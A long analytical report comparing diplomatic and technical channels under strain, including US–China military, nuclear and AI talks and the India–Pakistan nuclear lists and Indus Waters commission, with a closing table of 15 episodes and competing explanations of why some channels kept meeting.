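It is hard to know how much the arms sales explain the suspension. American weapons for Taiwan did not make all talks impossible, since China kept its military talks with the United States and the theatre commanders spoke less than two months after Lin's statement. China has a much smaller nuclear arsenal than the United States and has long said that Washington and Moscow should reduce theirs first, so it probably expected little from the arms control talks and had little to lose by giving them up. But it had attended in November 2023, so it was not opposed to them in all circumstances.

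Despite the halt, China gave the United States advance notice before test-firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific on 25 September 2024. No agreement between the two governments required this, and a single notice does not establish a regular practice.

### The position in 2025 and 2026

The maritime meetings continued in 2025 despite the worst trade dispute between the United States and China in decades. American and Chinese officers met in Shanghai at the beginning of April, the same week that President Trump announced sweeping new tariffs. Duties on both sides then rose above 100 percent for a time, but officers met again in Hawaii that November. Two meetings in a year is a modest record, and neither produced an announced agreement.

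In December 2025 Washington announced arms sales to Taiwan worth about $11 billion, one of the largest packages ever. China sanctioned 20 American defence companies and ten executives. Unlike in 2022, it did not announce that it was cancelling military talks.

It is unclear from public statements whether the maritime meetings kept to their schedule in 2026, or whether any contact on nuclear weapons that year amounted to the second round of talks that China had refused in 2024. The two governments agreed that September to set up the line for reporting AI incidents, so they were at least willing to create new channels.

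### Political conditions and guardrails

Beijing has consistently argued that talks need a political basis. Lin said in July 2024 that the United States must respect China's interests and create the conditions for dialogue, according to TASS's *China suspends arms control talks with US* (2024). Asia News Network's *Beijing suspends arms control consultations with US* (2024) reports that China nonetheless remained ready to communicate "on the basis of mutual respect, peaceful coexistence and win-win cooperation". These terms are broad enough for Beijing to decide for itself whether Washington has met them.

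The disagreement over how to build military ties is older than the dispute over nuclear talks. A 1999 study by the Center for Naval Analyses, which Kan summarises, found that the Americans began with junior officers and practical matters and hoped that understanding would grow from there. Chinese leaders, it found, wanted agreement on strategic questions before specific activities. Chen Zhou, a Chinese military researcher, said similarly in 2011 that Western militaries treated transparency as the way to build trust, whereas China's military thought trust had to come first.

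The other Chinese argument is that if safety talks make American patrols near China less risky, they also make them easier to continue. American officials call such talks guardrails, meaning rules and contacts that keep competition from turning into conflict. But American ships and aircraft patrol near China far more often than Chinese forces patrol near the United States. Li Shangfu told the Singapore conference in June 2023 that the way to prevent incidents was for other countries to keep their ships and aircraft away from China. Nixon used much the same reasoning in 1969 when he refused to separate arms talks from Soviet conduct elsewhere.

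The argument has some force, since a government that objects to a patrol has no obvious interest in making it comfortable. Kurt Campbell, who dealt with China at the Pentagon and the State Department, wrote in 2014 that China deters opponents by creating uncertainty, so closer understanding between the two forces could weaken its deterrent. But the argument works only if danger keeps American forces away, and the patrols continued through every suspension. The Chinese navy has also sent ships to gather intelligence off Hawaii and Guam, and it has its own interest in safe encounters there.

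The US position is that talks matter most when relations are bad. Michael Schiffer, a Pentagon official, said in 2011 that military contacts should be sustained and reliable, and that neither side should use them as a reward or punishment. Gates argued that they reduced miscommunication and miscalculation. The unanswered phone calls of 2001 partly support this view, because in the first hours after a collision each government needs to know what the other thinks has happened. They also show that a phone line doesn't help if nobody at the other end is allowed to talk.

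Some Americans doubted that misunderstanding was the main problem. Schriver thought China wanted to stop American reconnaissance more than it wanted the maritime agreement to work. If he was right, more meetings would have clarified the disagreement without reducing it. American practice has not been consistent either. Washington restricted contacts as punishment in 1989, 2001 and 2018, although the 2001 restrictions still allowed the maritime meetings.

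### Whether suspension won China anything

China did not get what it publicly demanded. The United States sold weapons to Taiwan in 2007, 2008, 2010 and 2011 despite repeated suspensions of talks, and was still selling them in 2025. The 1999 law also stayed in force, and the surveillance patrols continued.

There is better evidence that the prospect of losing contacts affected the timing of American actions. Kan notes that from 2008 Presidents Bush and Obama held back pending arms sales and then notified Congress of them together on a single day. Obama notified no major sales in 2009, the year of his first visit to Beijing. In 2011 Randy Forbes, a Republican congressman, accused the Pentagon of delaying its annual report on Chinese military power to suit the diplomatic calendar. The Pentagon blamed coordination between agencies. Holding sales back may have made matters worse, because a single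 large package attracts more attention and a long delay could lead Beijing to expect a change of policy.

The effect of the 2022 suspension is harder to judge because China also held large military exercises around Taiwan after Pelosi's visit. Her successor, Kevin McCarthy, met Taiwan's president in California in April 2023 instead of going to Taipei, but the prospect of more exercises was a stronger reason for caution than the loss of a few meetings.

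The clearest concession came in November 2023, when the United States lifted trade restrictions on a Chinese police forensic institute as China agreed to resume counternarcotics cooperation. The United States had imposed the restrictions in 2020 over abuses in Xinjiang, and Beijing had called them a barrier to cooperation. American officials badly wanted help against the chemicals used to make fentanyl, so withholding it gave China leverage. Withholding the maritime meetings gave China much less, because the United States could continue its flights and weapons sales without them.

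## India and Pakistan's nuclear lists and their river commission

India has more to withhold from Pakistan than China had from the United States. The Indus, Jhelum and Chenab, on which much of Pakistan's farming depends, flow through Indian-administered territory first. The 1960 Indus Waters Treaty leaves most of their water to Pakistan. It also created the Permanent Indus Commission, with one commissioner from each country, to oversee how the two sides carry out the treaty. The commission is a compliance channel, though not an arms control body. It is required to meet every year but last met in May 2022. The two governments still exchange lists of their nuclear installations every 1 January, as they have since 1992.

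### The nuclear lists

On 31 December 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations or help anyone else to do so. The text, which the American non-profit organisation NTI keeps as *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988), covers reactors, plants that make, enrich or reprocess fuel, any other site with nuclear material, and stores of significant quantities of radioactive material. Each government must give the other the latitude and longitude of its installations every 1 January and whenever there is a change.

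The annual exchange of nuclear lists requires two officials in each capital. On 1 January 2026, Pakistan's foreign ministry gave its list to a representative of the Indian High Commission in Islamabad, and India's foreign ministry gave its list to a Pakistani representative in New Delhi, according to the Pakistani ministry's *Annual Exchange of Lists of Nuclear Installations and Facilities* (2026). The state broadcaster News On AIR reported in *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026) that India's foreign ministry also announced the exchange, which was the 35th in a row.

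Four serious crises fell within that run:

| Crisis | Next list due | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| Kargil fighting, May–July 1999 | 1 January 2000 | Five months |
| Attack on India's parliament, 13 December 2001 | 1 January 2002 | 19 days |
| Mumbai attacks, 26–29 November 2008 | 1 January 2009 | Just under five weeks |
| Fighting of 6–10 May 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Nearly eight months |

The fixed date made some of these tests easier than they look. The fighting at Kargil and the fighting of May 2025 had each been over for months when the lists fell due. The hardest test was probably January 2002, when both armies were moving troops to the border. January 2026 was also difficult, because India had by then stopped cooperating under the water treaty and the two governments had cut their embassy staff.

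The Stanley Center's *Through the Sands of Time* (2024) calls the 1988 agreement the only one between India and Pakistan that both have "unfailingly implemented". That refers to exchanging their nuclear lists, but neither side verifies the other's list and the agreement doesn't provide for inspections. According to an NTI summary, it also doesn't require detailed disclosure of nuclear activities.

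A government therefore decides for itself what to include. It has a reason to list a site, since the other side can't avoid hitting a plant it doesn't know about, but also a reason to leave out a plant it wants to keep secret. The Stanley Center rightly says only that the two countries exchange the coordinates of "at least a set" of their facilities.

The agreement also did not create a commission where one side could ask about a missing site. The list is a notification, like the missile launch notices that Russia and the United States kept sending after their commission stopped meeting. If India thought Pakistan's list was incomplete, it would have to say so through ordinary diplomacy and might have to reveal how it knew.

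### The river commission through three wars

The river commissioners have much more to do. The treaty requires them to meet at least once a year, alternately in India and Pakistan, and whenever either commissioner asks. The two countries must send each other river data every month, and the commissioners tour the rivers and the works on them. If they can't settle a question, it can go to the neutral expert or the court of arbitration described earlier.

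Neither India nor Pakistan renounced the Indus Waters Treaty in 1965, 1971 or 1999, and it is often praised for surviving war. Outlook India's *Can India Legally Exit Indus Waters Treaty?* credits it with outlasting wars, border skirmishes and repeated diplomatic ruptures. The public record is much thinner on whether the commissioners met in each of those years.

The timing of the wars also helped the commission. The treaty sets the regular annual meeting for November unless the commissioners agree on another month. The 1965 war ended in September, the 1971 war began in December, and the Kargil fighting was over by the end of July 1999. The commissioners could therefore have held the required meeting in all three years without meeting during the fighting. The commission held its 118th meeting in May 2022, an average of almost two a year since 1960. That average makes a freeze of many years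 unlikely, but the commission could easily have missed one or two years.

There is some evidence that the treaty's procedures could also settle disputes. Syed Muhammad Mehar Ali Shah, Pakistan's commissioner, has harshly criticized India's conduct, but in Dawn's *India’s ‘abeyance’ claim has no standing under treaty law* he said that the two sides had resolved Pakistan's objections to India's Salal Dam through the treaty.

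In September 2016, after gunmen attacked an Indian army base at Uri in Kashmir, India suspended the commission's meetings over terrorism. This was the first time it had made the meetings depend on Pakistan's conduct on other issues. The commissioners met again the following March, and the suspension did less damage than the one that followed.

### A freeze that began before 2025

The commission had already stopped working when India declared the treaty in abeyance after the Pahalgam attack in April 2025, though many accounts date the end of its work from that declaration. Peoples' Review's *Escalating Indo-Pakistan water dispute* (2026) reports a speech in which Shah said that the commission had not met since May 2022, that there had been no tours of inspection, and that monthly data had been outstanding since August 2023. He was presenting Pakistan's case, which a long record of Indian neglect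 helps, so his statement about the data needs some caution, but the date of the last meeting is easier to check.

The earlier halt seems to have come mainly from a dispute over the treaty itself. Pakistan objects to two Indian hydroelectric plants, Kishenganga and Ratle, chiefly over how much water they can store. In 2016 it asked for a court of arbitration, and India then asked for a neutral expert to consider largely the same questions. The World Bank, which helps appoint both, let the two processes go ahead in October 2022, five months after the commission's last meeting. India refused to recognise the court and sent Pakistan formal notices asking to renegotiate the treaty.

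India's complaint about parallel proceedings was reasonable. *The river in between* (Khan, 2026) reports that the World Bank itself had said that running them at the same time posed "practical and legal challenges". But a commission that could meet would have been a good place to look for a solution.

When India put the Indus Waters Treaty in abeyance, it turned an undeclared freeze into a declared one and said the freeze would end only if Pakistan renounced support for terrorism. Pakistan denies giving such support, so it could not meet the condition without first admitting the charge. India also did not say who would judge whether Pakistan had met the condition.

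The June 2025 award of the Permanent Court of Arbitration lists India's other grounds, taken from its letter and later statements by officials. India argued that insecurity caused by terrorism had kept it from fully using its rights on the rivers. It also accused Pakistan of refusing to negotiate changes and of putting legal obstacles in the way of every Indian project. These last two complaints concern water and were years old. Pakistan told the arbitrators that India was using the Pahalgam attack to force a renegotiation it already wanted.

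Pakistan replied on 8 May 2025, while the two countries were exchanging military strikes. It wrote that abeyance is a term unknown to international law, and it quoted the rule that the treaty stays in force until both governments ratify another treaty ending it. It rejected the accusation of terrorism and the attempt to link it to water. Pakistan also denied refusing to discuss India's concerns. It invited India to take any claim of breach to the treaty's dispute procedures and said it would cooperate in setting up a court urgently. By 11 June India had not answered.

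Under the abeyance, India also gave up its preferred dispute process, which was moving forward. In January 2025 the neutral expert, whom India had asked for, had ruled that India's questions were within his authority. Outlook India reports that India stopped taking part in dispute proceedings, as well as commission meetings and data sharing.

### The court's rulings and the position in late 2026

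In May 2025 the court of arbitration asked both governments how the treaty's abeyance affected its authority. Only Pakistan replied. On 27 June the court ruled that the abeyance did not affect that authority, for two reasons. First, the treaty has no provision for one side to suspend it, and its compulsory system for settling disputes would be worthless if either side could halt a case by announcement. Second, under customary law, a court's authority depends on the situation when the case began, which was 19 August 2016.

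That was enough to decide the question, so the arbitrators did not rule on what India meant by abeyance or whether anything could justify it. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs went further in *Pakistan Welcomes the Supplemental Award Announced by the Court of Arbitration* (2025), claiming that the award vindicated Pakistan's view that the treaty "remains valid and operational". The arbitrators' reading of the treaty suggested this, but they did not decide the matter until 14 months later, when they rejected India's excuses in the award of August 2026.

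Meanwhile, the technical case continued in India's absence. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026) describes a May 2026 ruling on how much water a plant may store for short periods. India must base its calculation on a realistic projection of the plant's capacity and when it will generate electricity. If the plant will not simply serve peak demand, India must justify its projection with specific information and data.

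This rule is useful, but it can't replace the commissioners' normal exchange and discussion of that kind of information. The court can't use an award to make an absent government hand it over.

With its August 2026 ruling, the court also issued an order limiting construction at Ratle. Arab News quotes the court as prohibiting India from pouring concrete for the dam wall and power intake above certain levels until 90 days after the neutral expert's final decision, which the court expected in July 2027. India rejected this order too.

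Pakistan then wrote to the United Nations Security Council about the ruling, as it had about its earlier complaints in June. India dismissed the letter on 22 September. On 20 November, while Pakistan's climate minister was in Delhi for a regional meeting, India reiterated that the treaty remained in abeyance (Bishnu J, 2026, *India says no change in Indus Waters Treaty position*). India was by then able to invite a Pakistani minister, even though a meeting between the two countries' water engineers was still not possible.

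### Why the lists outlasted the commission's meetings

An obvious explanation is that the two governments can exchange the nuclear lists without holding a meeting. Nobody has to cross a border, apply for a visa or agree on an agenda, so a foreign ministry can hand over its list even when it has little other contact with the other side. A river commissioner has to travel to the other country and answer questions.

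But this can't be the whole explanation, because sending the monthly river data doesn't require a meeting either. If Shah is right, India stopped sending it in August 2023, twenty months before the Pahalgam attack, while the two countries kept exchanging nuclear lists.

The two exchanges differ more in who loses when they stop. India and Pakistan swap nuclear lists at the same time, and each gets the same sort of document it gives. If India withheld its list, Pakistan would presumably withhold its own, and neither would gain an advantage. The river data is much more valuable to Pakistan because Pakistan is downstream. Shah said that without it, Pakistan has to guess whether a change in the river is natural or caused by an Indian dam. He also said Pakistan kept sending its own data after the abeyance began and got nothing back, as one would expect if India has little need for Pakistan's data.

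India has less power to withhold the water itself than the word "abeyance" suggests. Outlook India reports that India has not diverted the rivers, mainly because it has not built the works to do so on a large scale. Shah himself said in early 2026 that the three western rivers were reaching Pakistan in their natural pattern, except in three episodes since the abeyance began, two in May 2025 and one that December, when the flow rose and then fell for a few days. Pakistan told the arbitrators that the first two were almost certainly caused by India emptying and refilling the reservoir at its Baglihar plant on the Chenab. India has therefore mostly withheld information and meetings, which it could do at once without building anything.

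Officials also have almost nothing to decide when they exchange the lists. The 1988 agreement fixes the date and the contents, and handing over coordinates doesn't concede anything in a dispute. The river commissioners discuss issues such as the height of a dam's outlets, which can reduce one country's electricity or the other's irrigation water. An Indian minister who wants to look firm after an attack can therefore gain something by stopping the commission. Refusing to send the nuclear list would put no pressure on Pakistan, and it would worry other governments that fear a nuclear war in South Asia.

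India had wanted to renegotiate the water treaty for years and had no comparable campaign against the 1988 agreement. It might therefore have stopped the commission because it disliked the rules the commission applied, even without the leverage of being upstream. India had both the grievance and the leverage, so we can't tell from this case how much each mattered.

The features that protected the lists also make them a poor substitute for a commission. An official who accepts a list on 1 January isn't entitled to an explanation of what is on it. By the summer of 2026, Shah had written to his Indian counterpart four times about sudden changes in the Chenab, asking each time what had happened at India's dams. He had received no reply.

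## The US–China talks on AI, 2023–2026

The nuclear lists and the river commission both rest on treaties that set out what each government has to do. The United States and China have no such treaty on AI. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a dialogue and set up a line for reporting AI incidents, but they accepted no obligations that either could verify. The line is therefore not yet a compliance channel, and either government could probably cancel a meeting without breaking any rule. The talks had already lapsed once, for more than two years, and linkage does not seem to have been the main reason.

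### Woodside, Geneva and Peru

President Biden and Xi Jinping started the talks at their November 2023 summit in Woodside, near San Francisco, which also restored military contacts. The Los Angeles Times describes their exchange as the first high-level discussion between the two governments about the dangers of AI. Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line, and the two sides authorized further talks.

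Delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the large American delegation arrived with high hopes and was quickly disappointed. The Chinese delegates treated the danger of AI escaping human control as an academic question and turned the conversation to American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. This is probably the American account, and Chinese participants might describe the meeting differently.

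It is debatable whether this was linkage. Companies need advanced chips to train and run AI models, so the Chinese delegates could reasonably regard export controls as part of the subject. It would be harder to argue that Taiwan arms sales belong in a meeting about nuclear weapons. The delegates also attended, and the newspaper does not report that they refused to discuss anything else until Washington lifted the controls. This seems more like a meeting without substance than a boycott, though we don't know what instructions the delegates had.

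Two former American officials explained the Chinese attitude differently. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials regard any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". He also thought they were less worried than the Americans because China was concentrating on using AI in its economy rather than on building systems that could match people at any intellectual task. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubted that the Chinese were so uninterested in such systems or so unaware of the risks. He said that Chinese technologists follow American work closely and that a shortage of computing power was holding them back. An alarming new model could change minds in Beijing if Sullivan was right, but Remler's account suggests that Beijing already understood the danger and had other reasons for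 avoiding the subject.

In Peru in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes the agreement more broadly, as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. These differ because a military could use AI to analyse warning data and still leave the decision to a person. Under either description, the agreement gave neither government a way to check what the other was doing.

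China had halted nuclear arms control talks over US arms sales to Taiwan four months earlier, but it evidently did not make every statement about nuclear weapons depend on those sales. A sentence agreed between leaders also required much less of China than a series of meetings would have.

### The lapse and the revival

The two governments do not appear to have held a second round like Geneva before Biden left office in January 2025. The reason is unclear, but the disappointing first session, the dispute over chips and the approaching American election could each have contributed.

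The longer gap that followed is easier to explain. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but "they didn't seem particularly interested". He was describing his political opponents, so his account alone is not conclusive. However, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, also said in May 2026 that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI. He said they saw AI as a winner-take-all race.

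This gap therefore seems to have come from a change of government and a lack of interest in Washington. There is no public sign that either side made AI talks depend on another dispute in 2025, although that year's trade war would have made the talks harder to arrange.

Interest returned in spring 2026 because of Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. People in industry and government regarded it as an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to break into government databases, banks and health systems. The Los Angeles Times reported that alarm in both capitals led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May. A senior American official said the channel's form and formality were "yet to be determined".

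*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed at the Beijing summit to begin a new round of AI safety talks. Former American officials argued that such talks would help Washington learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities, which is a reason to attend even if the two sides never agree on anything.

### The September 2026 agreement

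The new round took place inside the trade negotiations. Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* carries a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement that Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the "first" AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. The ministry either meant the first under that mechanism or did not count the Geneva talks. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the New York meetings also covered tariff cuts and an extension of the trade truce, and the ministry said follow-up work would go through the same mechanism.

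Linking the AI talks to the trade consultations gives them senior leaders who already meet often (the New York round was the eighth on trade). But it also exposes the AI talks to trade disputes. If the trade consultations broke down, the AI talks could stop too, even if nobody had decided to end them.

The dispute that took over the Geneva meeting may have had less effect this time. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) says that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, kept chip export controls off the agenda. It also says that China took part even though, less than two weeks earlier, American agencies had accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation, or training their models on the output of American ones. The article is a repost from a WeChat account, so both points need better confirmation.

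Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. The White House published the results on 25 September and China's State Council published its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. They agree that the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits and that the two countries will set up a communication channel for incidents. They differ in three places:

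| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The Chinese version does not use the term. This probably makes no practical difference unless somebody later argues that the two terms cover different systems.

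The difference in dates matters slightly more. The American wording allowed a meeting in October, and a very strict reader could take it to mean before November began. The Chinese wording specified November, as did Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency. A meeting in December would be late under both wordings. Neither the American nor the Chinese wording set a schedule beyond that one exchange or named the people who had to attend.

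American officials also opposed using the dialogue to produce international rules. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Their opposition makes it less likely that the talks will soon lead to obligations that a compliance channel could oversee.

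### The exchange due in November

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations, a non-profit group in New York, that in the talks the two sides would compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week to advance the dialogue.

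Only one outlet seems to have given a date for the next session. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, put it on 27 November and said officials had gone through several rounds of preparation on the agenda and participants. It also said He and Bessent had agreed in September to meet again in the fourth quarter, which is looser than either published text.

Neither government appears to have publicized that session by early December. It may have been held quietly or postponed. Either government could also say that the leaders' conversation about AI in Shenzhen on 19 November was the promised exchange, because neither text specified who had to take part. The military talks are better documented. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) gives dates and places for two working-group meetings that November, one on crisis communications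 and one under the 1998 maritime agreement.

After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent made a new claim about military AI, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says more generally that AI should always remain under human control.

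Bessent's version would go much further than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but it is much vaguer. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, he spoke of "any military decisions" and also said that AI should not independently authorize major military operations. The first description could cover a ship's gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile, while the second probably would not. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and there is little to monitor until they settle which description they mean.

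### What the incident channel still lacks

The incident channel has no publicly named operator, no published definition of an incident and no announced test date. On 10 November Bessent said the two countries were still setting it up, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert. By contrast, India and Pakistan's 1988 agreement, though modest, specifies what officials should send and when.

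The definition may be the hardest of these to settle. Stan reports that before the September summit, the United States proposed alerts for AI incidents that count as national security threats. According to Huxiu, the two sides had not agreed on who decides whether a threat is serious enough, and China insisted that neither government should be able to set the threshold alone. If a company's model broke into another country's computers, the company's own government might not consider this a national security threat, but the other country's government might well do so.

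Two days before the September talks, CNN disclosed a near miss that illustrates the problem. In Huxiu's retelling, an American military analyst used a chatbot that spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst realised that the report was baseless. Huxiu presents this as the origin of the incident channel, but American officials were already discussing a channel in May, and neither government has connected the two. A near miss like this might not count as an incident, and Washington might not have wanted to tell Beijing about it.

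The US side of the channel also has an information problem. In the opinion article *美中AI安全沟通渠道须具备什么要素*, 李 and 赫德林 argue that the companies building the most advanced models in both countries are not supplying the information the channel would carry. No US federal law expressly requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, and bills that would do so have stalled in Congress, though some states have passed reporting laws. The Trump administration's Super Intelligence Force is designing a way for companies to report incidents, but it is not a regulator and cannot enforce its recommendations. An American official willing to warn Beijing might therefore not know that an incident had occurred.

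### Trade, chips and Taiwan

Several disputes could reach the AI talks in the winter of 2026–27. This was the position in early December:

| Matter | Latest development | Next date |
|---|---|---|
| Trade truce | Extended, but with a dispute over rare earths | Expires 10 January 2027 |
| New US tariffs | In preparation | No date announced |
| Chip controls | New US rules on 16 November | Defence bill before Congress in December |
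| Taiwan | Xi warned Trump in Shenzhen | No fixed date for arms sales |
| Leaders' meetings | Shenzhen, 19 November | Miami, 14–15 December |

The next deadline after the Miami summit is the end of the trade truce that the two countries reached in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) cites American complaints that China has not kept its promise to ease supplies of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. Washington also plans tariffs over what it calls industrial overcapacity, which would partly replace duties that the US Supreme Court struck down in February. 李 (2026), in *中國外交部重申中美經貿立場 「關稅戰不符合任何一方利益」*, reports that the new tariffs are expected to stay within the truce, with a ceiling of 20 percent for China.

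The trade channel was still working on 13 November, when the Board of Trade that the two governments set up after the May summit held its first meeting by video, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Chip controls are closer to the subject of the AI dialogue and could be more dangerous to it. The rules of 16 November restrict remote access to certain advanced chips, which Chinese companies had been renting in data centres abroad. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'* reports that the ministry complained about the rules again on 1 December, and also about US Treasury sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups accused of stealing trade secrets.

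Bessent runs the Treasury and leads the AI dialogue for the United States. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that his department helped draft the latest curbs. He can therefore answer Chinese complaints with authority, but refusing to meet him would also be an obvious way for Beijing to protest. Congress may add to the dispute. UA.News' *China to engage both parties in the US Congress* describes proposals for the annual defence bill that would track licensed chips and close the remaining ways to access restricted chips through cloud services.

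For now, Trump and Xi are keeping relations stable. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Relying on the two leaders personally poses some risk to the AI dialogue, because the previous talks lapsed when Biden left office.

Taiwan is the least predictable item on the calendar because the United States could announce an arms sale at any time. If Trump holds sales back to protect the Miami summit, as Bush and Obama did, the announcement could fall close to the end of the truce. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the United States should do the right thing on Taiwan and avoid a major disruption to relations, and Trump replied that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. China made the nuclear talks depend on Taiwan, but so far it does not appear to have done the same with the AI dialogue.

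## What separates the channels that kept meeting from those that stopped

The US–China AI talks lapsed mainly because the US government lost interest after a change of administration, so they are weak evidence of how a channel fares in a crisis, and the other cases are better. The table lists 15 episodes in which a dispute tested a channel or a routine exchange.

| Channel and trigger | Duty | Participants | Publicity | Venue | Who needed it | Who stopped it | Outcome and gap |
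|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva commission: Afghanistan, 1979 | Twice a year | Ambassador or general | Private | Geneva | Both | Nobody | Met, no gap |
| Geneva commission: airliner and missile walkout, 1983 | Twice a year | Ambassador or general | Private, with public accusations | Geneva | Both | Nobody | Probably met, settled little |
| Navy review: Afghanistan, 1979 | Yearly | Admirals | Low | Moscow | Both | Nobody | Met and worked, no gap |
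| Navy review: airliner, 1983 | Yearly | Admirals | Low | Moscow | Both | Nobody | Met and worked, no gap |
| Navy review: Nicholson killing, 1985 | Yearly | Admirals | Low | Washington | Both | Soviet Union, after US restrictions | Froze, meeting again by 1988 |
| Navy review: Crimea, 2014 | Yearly | Admirals | Low | Either country | Both | United States, apparently | Froze, 19 months between meetings |
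| New START commission: Crimea, 2014 | Twice a year | Commissioners | Private | Geneva | Both | Nobody | Met and worked, no gap |
| New START commission: Ukraine, 2022 | Twice a year | Commissioners | Private | Cairo (planned) | Mainly the US | Russia | Froze, never met again |
| Launch notices: Ukraine, 2022 | Before each launch | No meeting | Low | None | Both | Nobody | Continued |
| US–China maritime meeting: arms sales, 2007 | Yearly | Officers | Low | Either country | Mainly the US | China | Froze, four months late |
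| US–China maritime meeting: Pelosi visit, 2022 | Yearly | Officers | Low | Either country | Mainly the US | China | Froze for 20 months |
| US–China nuclear talks: arms sales, 2024 | None | Senior officials | Announced | Washington | Mainly the US | China | Froze, no second round by the end of 2025 |
| River commission: Uri attack, 2016 | Yearly | Engineers | High | Either country | Mainly Pakistan | India | Froze for about six months |
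| River commission: Pahalgam attack, 2025 | Yearly | Engineers | High | Either country | Mainly Pakistan | India | Already frozen since 2022 |
| Nuclear lists: fighting of May 2025 | Every 1 January | Ministry and embassy staff | Announced | Both capitals | Both | Nobody | Exchanged on time |

Eight of these episodes ended in a freeze, and the parties had a duty to meet in seven of them. A duty to meet therefore can't be what separates the channels that kept meeting from those that stopped.

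There are three main explanations for why some channels kept meeting and others stopped. The first is that channels last when they have fixed dates, privacy and technical staff. The second is that they last when each side would immediately lose something if they stopped. The third is that some governments seem to suspend talks as a standard response to an offence. The best tests of these explanations compare different channels during a single crisis, because the governments and the dispute are the same.

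### Design

The Moscow navy review of May 1980 is the best evidence that a channel's design helps keep it meeting. The Pentagon was ready to postpone the review until a lawyer pointed out that the agreement required it. Design also helps make meetings useful. Before the first navy review in 1973, according to Winkler, Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel told the American delegates not to posture or hunt for secrets, and to accept that the Russians could be right. That review led to the protocol that extended the agreement to merchant ships.

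But the design of the channels does not easily explain Carter's decisions in January 1980. He cancelled meetings of the health and agriculture committees, although they had agreed dates and technical subjects, and postponed a meeting on conventional arms. He kept the talks on chemical and radiological weapons because, as Brzezinski put it, they were "in our interest".

The New START commission is even harder to explain by its rules. It met regularly after Russia annexed Crimea but stopped in 2022, and its confidentiality and required sessions were the same both times, so they can't account for the difference.

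Privacy is a poor predictor of whether a channel keeps meeting. New START's sessions were confidential and stopped, while India and Pakistan announce their exchange of nuclear lists every year and have never missed one. Privacy probably matters more for whether delegates can speak frankly than for whether they attend.

A legal duty seems to work only when officials want to keep the agreement. The lawyer's argument succeeded in 1980 because the Pentagon did not want to renegotiate the navy agreement. Lawfare reports that Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, and a co-author made a similar argument to Russia's case in 2023. They said that US aid to Ukraine did not change what the treaty required, and so could not justify suspending it. The legal argument was good, but Moscow had already decided that it could do without the commission.

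### Interest

In 2023 Russia and then the United States stopped sending New START's own notifications but kept sending launch notices. The two countries' interests explain this well, because an unannounced launch is dangerous within minutes, while a missing report about a launcher does little harm that day. The day after Putin announced the suspension, deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov told reporters that the treaty's limits and the launch notices were "enough to ensure predictability", according to TASS. The launch notices also had a separate legal basis, a 1988 agreement. Both explanations may be right, since Russia could have suspended that agreement too but said it would not.

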